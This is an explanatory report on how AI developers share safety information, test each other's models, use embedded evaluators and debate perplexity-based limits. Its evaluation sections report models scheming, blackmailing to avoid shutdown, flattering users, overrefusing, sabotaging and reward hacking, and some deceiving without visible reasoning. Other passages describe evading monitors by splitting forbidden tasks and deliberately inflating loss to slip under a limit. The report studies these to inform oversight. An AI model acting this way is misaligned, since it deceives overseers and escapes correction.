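Economists studied this problem before AI companies faced it. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modeled companies that pay to protect their own computers and can learn from one another's efforts. When the companies share information, each spends less on security, but the industry's security can still improve because each dollar helps more than one company. Without rewards for sharing or penalties for refusing, however, each company tries to free ride, benefiting from the others' spending while withholding what it has learned.

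Suppose, for example, that an attack would cost either of two companies 100, and that a company's chance of being attacked is 1/(1 + z), where z is the number of units of security work it can draw on. Each unit costs 1. A company on its own does best to buy 9 units, which cuts its chance of being attacked to 10 percent. Its expected loss is then 10, and its total cost is 19.

Suppose that a company can pass on half the value of its work. If both do so, each needs to buy only 6 units, because it gets the benefit of another 3 from its rival. The chance of an attack is still 10 percent, but each company's cost falls to 16. Sharing takes some staff time and legal advice, so assume it costs the sender 0.5. The next table shows what each company pays once both have adjusted their spending, with A's cost first.

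| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 16.5, 16.5 | 19.5, 14.5 |
| **A withholds** | 14.5, 19.5 | 19, 19 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company saves money by withholding, whatever the other does, so both withhold and pay 19 instead of 16.5. Sharing also does not automatically make anyone safer. In this example, both companies spent less when they shared, and the chance of an attack did not change. An AI developer could likewise cut its in-house testing team once rivals began sending it their jailbreaks.

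Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, two companies compete on price, and customers buy more when they trust the products' security. Sharing security information and spending on security then reinforce each other. Sharing is worth more when the companies' products are close substitutes, and larger companies gain more from it.

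Chatbots are close substitutes, so this model would predict that the Forum's members share a lot of information. But it assumes that customers notice and reward better security. They are more likely to do so after their own data leaks than when the risk of catastrophe falls slightly. The 2003 model, in which other companies' work replaces a company's own, may fit catastrophic risk better.

Sharing and safety spending also reinforce each other for a practical reason. A description of a jailbreak is of little use to a company without engineers who can test it and repair the safeguard. Companies that already invest in safety therefore benefit most from the exchange, and a member that laid off its testers would soon find the warnings harder to use.

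Forum members deal with one another year after year, which should discourage free riding, as it did among the steelmakers who traded know-how. But free riding was easier to spot among steelmakers, because a refusal to answer a telephone call was obvious. If a Forum member sends nothing for six months, the others cannot easily tell whether it is withholding discoveries, has stopped looking for flaws or hasn't found any.

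### Experience in cybersecurity and aviation

American banks, power companies and other industries have exchanged warnings about hackers since the late 1990s, through groups called information sharing and analysis centers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave these exchanges a firmer legal basis. It lets companies voluntarily share information about threats with the government and with one another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). According to Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025), the law also limited companies' liability and antitrust exposure, exempted the shared information from public-records requests and restricted how regulators could use it.

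The law lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress later extended it to September 30, 2026, and in September 2026 the House of Representatives approved a further extension to December 11, as Alger (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*. Such short renewals are a poor basis for an exchange that depends on trust, because a company's lawyers have to ask whether the protection will still exist when a dispute reaches court.

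Legal protection does not ensure that anyone shares much. *Will Congress reaffirm US cyber threat sharing framework before it's too late* (Biometric Update, 2025) describes a Government Accountability Office audit, which found that seven lead federal agencies had fully carried out the law's requirements and adopted a system that automatically shares technical details of attacks. But in 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of items passing through that system had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency had stopped contributing.

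The aviation industry has found a better way to get people to admit mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration asked pilots to report dangerous mistakes, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names, and a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Flying has become much safer since then, but better aircraft, training and air traffic control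 also contributed, so nobody can say exactly how much the reports helped.

The Frontier Model Forum can't punish companies, which should encourage them to be frank. But unlike NASA, it belongs to the companies that send the reports, and it doesn't regularly publish lessons from those reports for everyone else. A company outside the Forum could be in TWA's position. The Forum said in February 2026 that it planned to try sharing with other AI companies, which would reduce this danger.

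### The US government's clearinghouse

In June 2026 the White House ordered a separate exchange for flaws in ordinary software. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that volunteered to take part. AI models had become so good at finding software flaws that programmers were struggling to deal with all the reports. According to CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, the White House issued the order because of concern about Mythos, an Anthropic model that could expose weaknesses in the computers of banks and hospitals.

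Two days after President Trump signed it, Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, because building on trusted relationships would be faster. The government went ahead anyway, and in July the White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle and announced that it was already receiving reports. The Treasury runs it with help from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Department of War. A senior official told reporters that the clearinghouse would also use models such as Mythos to look for flaws, as CyberScoop reported in *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026).

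Someone who finds a flaw reports it to the clearinghouse through an online system at Carnegie Mellon University, where software removes duplicates and ranks the reports by urgency. Experts at the university's CERT Coordination Center then work with the makers of the flawed program to fix it before the flaw becomes public. The clearinghouse is also supposed to keep organizations from wasting effort by scanning the same programs.

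Sorting and ranking reports of software flaws could be useful. Attackers can now turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes, and in March 2026 the security company Mandiant found that repairs came an average of seven days after the attacks. Katie Moussouris, an expert on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse that checked reports and sent repairs to everyone affected would have "real value if it is executed well" (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

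Moussouris doubted that it would be. The center at Carnegie Mellon has too few analysts, so reports might wait for weeks or months. A single collection of unrepaired flaws would also be a tempting target for spies. Because taking part is voluntary, researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever software they like and reporting flaws directly to its makers. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the software company Corridor, saw no need for the project and wanted the government to rebuild CISA's staff and relationships instead.

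Choosing the Treasury recreates the problem aviation had before NASA became involved. The department includes the agency that supervises national banks, and banks are among the organizations the clearinghouse most wants to hear from. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that submitting flaws could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The 2015 law does not remove that worry, because its main protections might be temporary, as K&L Gates told clients in July in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

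A month after the launch, the government had explained little about how Gold Eagle would work with similar projects started by IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and the security company Chainguard. Its relation to the Carnegie Mellon system was also unclear. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* (2026) placed the clearinghouse within that system, while ExecutiveGov reported that CISA considered it an additional channel. By September companies could choose among federal, state and private initiatives, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. More choice may not be an advantage, since a warning sent to one exchange may not reach the members of another.

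The most serious discoveries may bypass all these exchanges. OpenAI and Anthropic took the weaknesses they found in the internet's encryption straight to the government. That was sensible because only a few people should know about such a finding, and it suggests that the clearinghouse will be most useful for the large number of more ordinary flaws.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum's brief of May 2026 distinguishes three activities that people often confuse.

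| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When** | Continuously, often before any harm | After a serious event, by a set deadline | As soon as someone discovers the event |
| **Who is involved** | Developers, researchers and governments inform one another | A developer informs an authority | The developer's own teams work with those affected and outside experts |
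| **Purpose** | Learning and prevention | Public oversight | Stopping the harm and repairing the damage |

After an escape like that of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, the developer would have to stop the agents, warn the owners of the systems they had entered and, if the law required it, notify an authority. Learning how the agents got out would help other developers check their own test environments. The Frontier Model Forum helps only with sharing this information between companies, and its slides for a government workshop state that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

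Confusing voluntary exchange between companies, mandatory reporting to a regulator and emergency response can do harm. The brief warns that companies will send each other fewer messages if a message can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. It also recommends leaving most near misses to voluntary exchange, because a rule that covers every odd result would give the authorities more reports than they could handle. A regulator that learns of a disaster in progress can do little unless it has people ready to act.

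The members have an obvious interest in keeping regulators at a distance, and the brief's argument would be dangerous if it let a company substitute a private warning for a public report. A law could avoid this by requiring a developer to report any serious harm its model caused, whether or not it had told its rivals, while barring the regulator from using the private warning as evidence against it. Aviation already works roughly this way, since a pilot's confidential report does not replace the investigation of a crash.

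## Testing a rival's models and sharing outside evaluators

A company can ask a rival to look for flaws in its models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models this way in the summer of 2025. Since then, several large developers have also let in outside evaluators, which test models and inspect safety work but sell no competing product.

### The 2025 exercise

Each company took the safety tests it used on its own models and ran them on the other's released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly, and o3 and o4-mini, which reason in writing first. The Claude models can work either way. OpenAI (2025) said that both companies had relaxed some safeguards outside the models because these would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public API and usually left their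 reasoning switched on.

| OpenAI's test | What happened in it | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeping a secret** | A simulated user tried to extract a password from the model's hidden instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 |
| **Obeying the operator** | A user kept pressing the model to break a rule in those instructions | The Claude models came slightly ahead of o3 and well ahead of the rest |
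| **Resisting jailbreaks** | The model faced 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse than the others |
| **Avoiding false statements** | The model answered factual questions without using the web | The Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| **Scheming** | The model faced 13 staged tasks that tempted it to deceive, 100 times each | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least |

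The jailbreak test shows how hard it is to grade a competitor's models fairly. A program scored the answers and put the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read many of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the program's mistakes. For example, one prompt asked what a landlord who despised babies and disabled people could tell them instead of the truth. Opus 4 replied with lawful ways to screen tenants, and the program counted this as a failure.

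The Claude models were vulnerable to harmful requests rephrased as history. Both answered a question about the most effective tactics for promoting racism "in the past", while o3 and o4-mini resisted it. But the Claude models' answers, which covered segregation laws and propaganda, read much like a history lesson. OpenAI had also chosen the 60 questions to probe areas that its own policies prohibit, so the test partly measured whether a rival's models followed OpenAI's rules.

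In the scheming tests, which OpenAI had designed with Apollo Research, an agent might have to promise its supervisor never to use a powerful tool before it could get access to that tool. The two companies' models schemed about equally often on average but differed in how easy they were to catch. When o3 planned to lie, it usually said so openly in its chain of thought, whereas Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception and deceived anyway. This finding is useful to Anthropic because it affects whether reading a model's reasoning is a reliable way to supervise it.

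Anthropic relied more on automation. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of its report, agents based on Claude generated thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Another agent ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long, and researchers built some fictional scenarios by hand. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more likely than the Claude models or o3 to help simulated users make drugs or biological weapons or plan terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request.

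All the models tested would attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down if a scenario gave them a strong enough reason and an easy opportunity. All of them sometimes told users what they wanted to hear, and Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to end up endorsing a simulated user's delusions. The cautious o3 wrongly refused about 4 percent of requests in extreme cases, compared with less than 1 percent for Sonnet 4. The Claude models succeeded more often at subtle sabotage, but mainly because they were better at long tasks in general.

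The results for o4-mini are the best argument for the exercise. The model did well in OpenAI's jailbreak test but badly in Anthropic's simulated misuse. A model can be good at recognizing disguised harmful requests and still comply with open ones when its instructions are permissive. A developer that tested only with disguised requests would miss this.

### What the two companies learned

OpenAI thought Anthropic's results largely confirmed OpenAI's own priorities, such as reducing flattery and help with misuse. It valued the more unusual scenarios, including those about whistleblowing and spirituality, because they tested its models on subjects it did not normally prioritize. It also wanted more standardized testing software, which would make another round easier. Anthropic was "not acutely concerned" about sabotage or loss of control by any of the models, but was somewhat concerned about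 misuse and flattery in all of them except o3. Anthropic released its test materials so that others could use them.

Both companies warned that their scenarios were artificial. OpenAI had developed many of its tests against its own models, so they could miss weaknesses specific to Claude. Anthropic used Claude to summarize and score much of the output, which may have introduced bias. Anthropic's test software didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models. Some of Anthropic's tests also required a feature that OpenAI does not offer to outside customers.

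The exercise also came too late to affect the decision to release these models. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time it published the results, and it answered several criticisms by pointing to improvements in the new model. Companies risk less by letting a rival test a model they are about to replace. Testing a model while its developer is still deciding whether to release it would be more valuable, but harder to agree on.

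### A rival as critic

Developers of similar models are among the people best qualified to find flaws in an advanced model. They also bring different habits, and comparing their findings with the developer's can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. For example, a developer might know of 20 flaws in its model, and a rival might find 15, including 10 the developer already knew about. The rival has then found half of the flaws the developer knew about. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are 30 in total. The two companies know of 25 between them, so about 5 remain undiscovered.

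This estimate is too optimistic if the two teams look in the same places. If all 15 flaws the rival found had been on the developer's list, the same calculation would suggest that none remained. OpenAI noted that many of Anthropic's tests were close to its own research agenda, so agreement between the two companies offers only limited reassurance.

A rival also has reasons to be unfair. A harsh report could win it customers, and a lenient one could encourage the other company to be lenient in return. The 2025 reports contain some evidence against both kinds of bias. Anthropic ranked a competitor's model above its own, and OpenAI defended Claude against judgments by OpenAI's own grading program. These admissions are credible because they went against each company's interests, but they come from a first attempt that both companies wanted to present as a success, and neither stood to lose a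 large contract over it.

Testing a rival's model exposes both companies' methods. The tester might train its own model on the rival's answers and reasoning, a practice called distillation. The developer can record the test questions and train its next model to pass them. The tests probably gave away little. OpenAI's jailbreak set had about 1,200 prompts for each model (60 × 20) and its scheming set had 1,300 runs (13 × 100), which is far too narrow a sample for copying a general assistant. Wider access over a longer period would be riskier.

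At about the same time, in August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude in building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that this affected a different OpenAI team from the one that ran the tests. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the cutoff and the tests were unrelated. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. Safety researchers can apparently cooperate during a dispute between their companies, but they need the companies' permission.

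### The talks of September 2026

It is unclear whether the two companies have repeated the exercise, but in 2026 they began wider safety talks that included Google DeepMind. On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the three had been working together on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane compared this to airlines' cooperation on safety and saw no need for an exemption from competition law. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* cites people familiar with the discussions as saying that they began before Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate their testing and auditing.

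The talks led to a plan for an industry standards body, which the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The body would support outside tests of models before release and certify the auditors, according to Li Jia's (2026) Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The planners had not decided whether it should also run tests itself. The companies seem to be moving from testing one another's models toward agreeing on shared evaluators.

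The possible scientific advisers to the new body included Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, a non-profit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models. Some people on the list had not yet been approached, and Barnes may never take the job. But if the head of an evaluator advised a body that certified evaluators and was created by the largest companies it oversaw, outsiders would reasonably want to know whether the evaluator and the body were independent enough to refuse each other or those companies.

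### One evaluator inside several companies

If four companies all test each other's models, they need 12 separate access arrangements (4 × 3), but if they share one outside evaluator, they need only four. For six companies, the numbers are 30 and six. The evaluator can also use the same methods at every company, and a company may show it unreleased models and internal documents that no competitor could be allowed to see.

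From February 16 to March 16, 2026, the outside evaluator METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their businesses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concerns the danger of a *rogue deployment*, in which agents operate outside their developer's control. METR could not have examined this danger by testing public models through a programming interface, because the danger depends on the agents' permissions and how closely people watch them.

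Readers of such a report need to know whether the companies removed anything important. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. Companies can then keep information secret without leaving readers to guess whether it would change the conclusions, but readers must still trust METR's judgment of what is important.

METR had already tried this with individual companies. In 2025 it read the full version of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage work, and found the cuts in the public version justified on balance. When Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version dated February 11 and then a revision it received on March 3. METR promised to publish another review if changes in Anthropic's final public version materially affected its opinions. Without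 such a promise, a company could get a favorable review and then change the document.

Besides reading reports, METR has had a staff member spend three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its agents. METR says the staff member found several new vulnerabilities. METR also lists among its recent work an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026 and a brief investigation of the agents that hacked Hugging Face.

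### The terms of access

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a more lasting arrangement, Anthropic in *An update on independent evaluators* and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators** | Six METR staff members | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| **Access** | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
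| **Publication** | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | The assessors publish independently |
| **Company's influence on the text** | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's terms give METR more freedom to follow unexpected leads. An assessor with an agreed scope may find that the most worrying evidence lies just outside it. OpenAI's arrangement involves four organizations with different specialties, which are less likely to all miss the same problem than six colleagues from one organization. Anthropic has other evaluators too, but they get less access and more limited rights to publish.

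A developer's power to ask for a delay in publishing a report may matter as much as its power to redact one. If an assessor finds a flaw that attackers could exploit, delaying the report until engineers have fixed it protects the public. But developers replace their models often, so a report that appears three months late may describe a model that customers have stopped using, as happened to some extent in 2025. A fixed maximum delay would allow time for repairs without letting a company hold back the report until its findings no longer mattered.

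Anthropic compared the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank, but bank examiners answer to a government that can compel the bank to let them in. METR and the other assessors depend on the companies' consent, and an evaluator that expects to lose its access after a damaging report may soften the report. Government pressure could reduce this problem. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House has set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for leading developers to hire outside safety auditors. A company can still choose a more accommodating auditor, so the deadline will help only if auditors have to meet a common standard.

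### Can lessons pass from one client to another?

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may learn something at one that would make the other safer. Suppose it finds that one company's monitoring misses agents that split a forbidden task into small, innocent-looking steps. Telling the other company directly would break a confidence and could expose the first company to attack, but if METR says nothing, the other company is left with a flaw that METR has good reason to suspect.

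The evaluator can avoid this choice by adding the trick to its standard tests, trying it on the second company's monitoring, and reporting only what it finds there. The second company then learns about its own weakness without learning the first company's secret. Sharing knowledge this way works better for flaws and tests than for remedies, because recommending a particular repair may disclose how another client's system operates.

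Publishing general lessons helps companies outside the arrangement, but it offers little anonymity. If a report attributed a failure to one of four participating companies, each of the other three could narrow the source to three companies, and gossip among engineers would probably identify it. METR published its general approach to protecting confidential information in February 2026. Its clients also need to trust that its staff, who see far more than a rival's testers did in 2025, won't pass on anything useful for building better models. An evaluator could assign different people to each company, but that would also reduce the sharing of safety lessons.

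### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator can read every document it receives and still miss a problem that any engineer on the project could have pointed out, so much depends on whether employees feel free to talk to it. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a case that partly concerned this question.

OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. The three researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said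 they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintained that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The two accounts are partly compatible. A researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still give it information that company policy protects, and a company can enforce a genuine policy in a way that frightens others. Deciding between the accounts would require knowing what the researchers disclosed, what the policy allowed and whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches unrelated to safety. About five weeks after the announcement, OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors. This makes it unlikely that the company objected to all contact with METR, but it is also consistent with wanting to control that contact more tightly.

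Employees who remain at a company have difficulty knowing what they may tell an assessor. A written rule could list the few things they must not disclose, such as customers' private data, and protect them from punishment for anything else they tell the assessor in good faith. Without such a rule, a cautious engineer who notices a problem has a reason to keep quiet, even when the assessor works in the same office.

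## Agreeing on a common safety standard

An auditor can compare two developers' models only if they measure the same thing in the same way. A common standard for testing, securing or reporting on models would save developers, evaluators and governments a lot of duplicated work. But each developer prefers the standard that suits its own models, customers and costs.

### Why each side prefers its own standard

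Choosing a standard is therefore a battle of the sexes. If nothing settles which standard wins, the payoffs used earlier for this game give an equilibrium in which each company insists on its own standard with probability 5/7. They then adopt the same standard only 41 percent of the time, and each gets about 2.1 on average, less than the 3 it would get if both used its rival's standard.

AI developers prefer different safety standards because of ordinary differences between their businesses. A company that rents its computers from a cloud provider wants security rules that the provider can satisfy. A company that already pays for outside audits loses little if audits become compulsory, and gains if its rivals have to start paying for them too.

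The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner compared two ways of settling such disputes in *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (1988). Firms can talk in a committee until one side gives way, or they can leave it to the market, where any firm can go ahead with its own standard and hope that others follow. The committee was slower but reached agreement more often, and on balance the firms did better with it. They did better still when they could both talk and go ahead alone. Delay may do more harm in AI than in most industries, because a test designed for this year's models may be too easy for next year's.

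Choosing a shared way of measuring or reporting is a battle of the sexes, but obeying a limit on how capable models may become can still be a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that secretly exceeds the limit gains a lead.

### How a standard can shut out competitors

A costly rule can be profitable for a large company if it burdens competitors more. Suppose a standard requires a $20 million audit of each model. One audit would cost a developer with annual sales of $20 billion 0.1 percent of those sales, while it would cost a start-up with sales of $40 million half. If the rule drove out enough small rivals to raise the large developer's sales by 1 percent, that developer would bring in another $200 million a year.

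Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, cannot monitor how people use a downloaded model or withdraw it if it proves dangerous. A rule that requires both monitoring and withdrawal would in effect ban open-weight models. That may be justified for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but banning a weak model would remove a competitor without making anyone much safer. A standard can limit the harm to competition by applying its expensive requirements only to the most capable models, and a common fund can pay for small developers' tests.

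Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers in September 2026 of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was about who writes them. Cohere would gain from lighter rules, so he isn't a neutral critic. But his point about authorship is good, because companies that draft a rule know best which requirements they already meet.

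### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a measure on which developers could base limits for future models (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Models learn to do this in pretraining, the first stage of training, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text.

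Suppose that a test text has three tokens, and that the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 before seeing them. To calculate the log-perplexity, also called *loss*, take the natural logarithm of each probability, change its sign and average the results:

(0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08)/3 = 1.39.

The perplexity is e to the power of 1.39, or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

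OpenAI measures loss on its own internal source code (KIberblick, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

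Pachocki did not name a figure for the limit. The passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) calls for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough, for example by finding a successor to monitoring models' written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit.

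Publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, but Pachocki thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing the loss curve of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan offered to work on shared measures, but gave three reasons why loss alone would make a poor limit.

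### Progress that perplexity misses

Kaplan's most important objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. The next table uses figures from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, uses 59 sets of tests.

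| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.90 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | about 0.90 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The objection matters more in some periods than in others. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onward. A limit on loss would have missed most of the progress in those three years, but it would affect OpenAI's recent models much more.

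In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure the gap using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. For a given loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of the progress (margin of error 35 to 75 percent) would have continued even if loss had not changed. If the result also holds for the leading closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

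Ivanov doubts the result will transfer exactly. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and talent into reinforcement learning, so progress might slow by less than half. They might also exhaust the easiest gains there and slow by more than half. Either way, the experiment supports Kaplan's objection, but the limit could still be useful because a substantial slowdown could give safety researchers time.

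### Can companies manipulate the measure?

A company normally wants its model to score well, but under a limit it would want the model to look worse than it is. Kaplan thinks making it look worse would cost almost nothing. According to Phoenix Technology's *OpenAI Proposes a "Speed Limit" for AI, Anthropic Responds* (2026), a company could change its training so that the loss rose while the model stayed just as capable.

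A company might easily be able to raise its model's average loss on purpose. Suppose it trains the model to underestimate the probability of one token in every hundred by a factor of 22,000. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so the average loss rises by about 10/100, or 0.1, which is more than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Customers might never notice if the affected tokens were unimportant or if later training corrected the fault.

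Perplexity can also mislead without any cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a more accurate model can have worse perplexity. For example, a model that gives the right token a probability of 0.9 nine times out of ten and 0.0001 the tenth time has an average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of 1.02. A model that always gives the right token 0.4 and a wrong one 0.5 has a lower loss, 0.92, even though its best guess is wrong every time. Such cases are probably rare among large models trained in similar ways, so deliberate manipulation is the greater worry.

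In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman agreed with Kaplan that perplexity would be easy to manipulate. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures would be even easier to manipulate, although a company could still deliberately sabotage its perplexity score. An outside evaluator could make sabotage harder by choosing the test text in secret and inspecting how the company trained the model, so the measure's trustworthiness depends on the evaluator's access.

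### Whose text, and whose tokens?

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose that two models predict a text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one company's software divides the text into 1,200 tokens and the other's divides it into 1,500, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. A limit of 0.8 per token would stop the second company but not the first, although neither model is better.

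Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a careless limit would restrict Anthropic first. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that an adjustment would be easy. Measuring loss per character instead of per token does remove this distortion, and Ivanov made a similar correction. But Davidmanheim's complaint was that the other side should not have to explain why a common rule needs adjusting to be fair.

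Choosing the test text is harder. Under a limit, each company would prefer a text that its own models predict badly. OpenAI cannot share its private source code with rivals. A model trained on more code will also do better on a test of code. Ivanov found that switching between code, web pages and other text made little difference to the trend, which suggests that companies could agree on one mixture without losing much. Anthropic and OpenAI still measure loss on different data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their curves but not the heights, and cannot tell which company a common limit would stop first.

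### What Anthropic would measure instead

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to cheat for rewards. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage, and Kaplan reports evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI's experiments with reward hacking also showed that the danger is real. But companies already have strong commercial reasons to use reinforcement learning wherever it works, so the limit would increase a risk that already exists.

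Kaplan would add three measures to loss: how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic had already published figures on the third in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise argues that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

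Limiting the computing power used in training would be simpler, but that measure has also become less effective. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Combining measures would fix the worst fault in OpenAI's proposal. A limit on any model with a loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 140 would stop GPT-4.5 because of its loss, and o1 and o3 because of their scores. A company would have to hide its progress on both measures to evade the limit. The two companies disagree less than headlines suggest, since Pachocki also wanted other measurements and Kaplan also wants to track loss. They lack a body that could choose the tests, run them and tell a company to stop.

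### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

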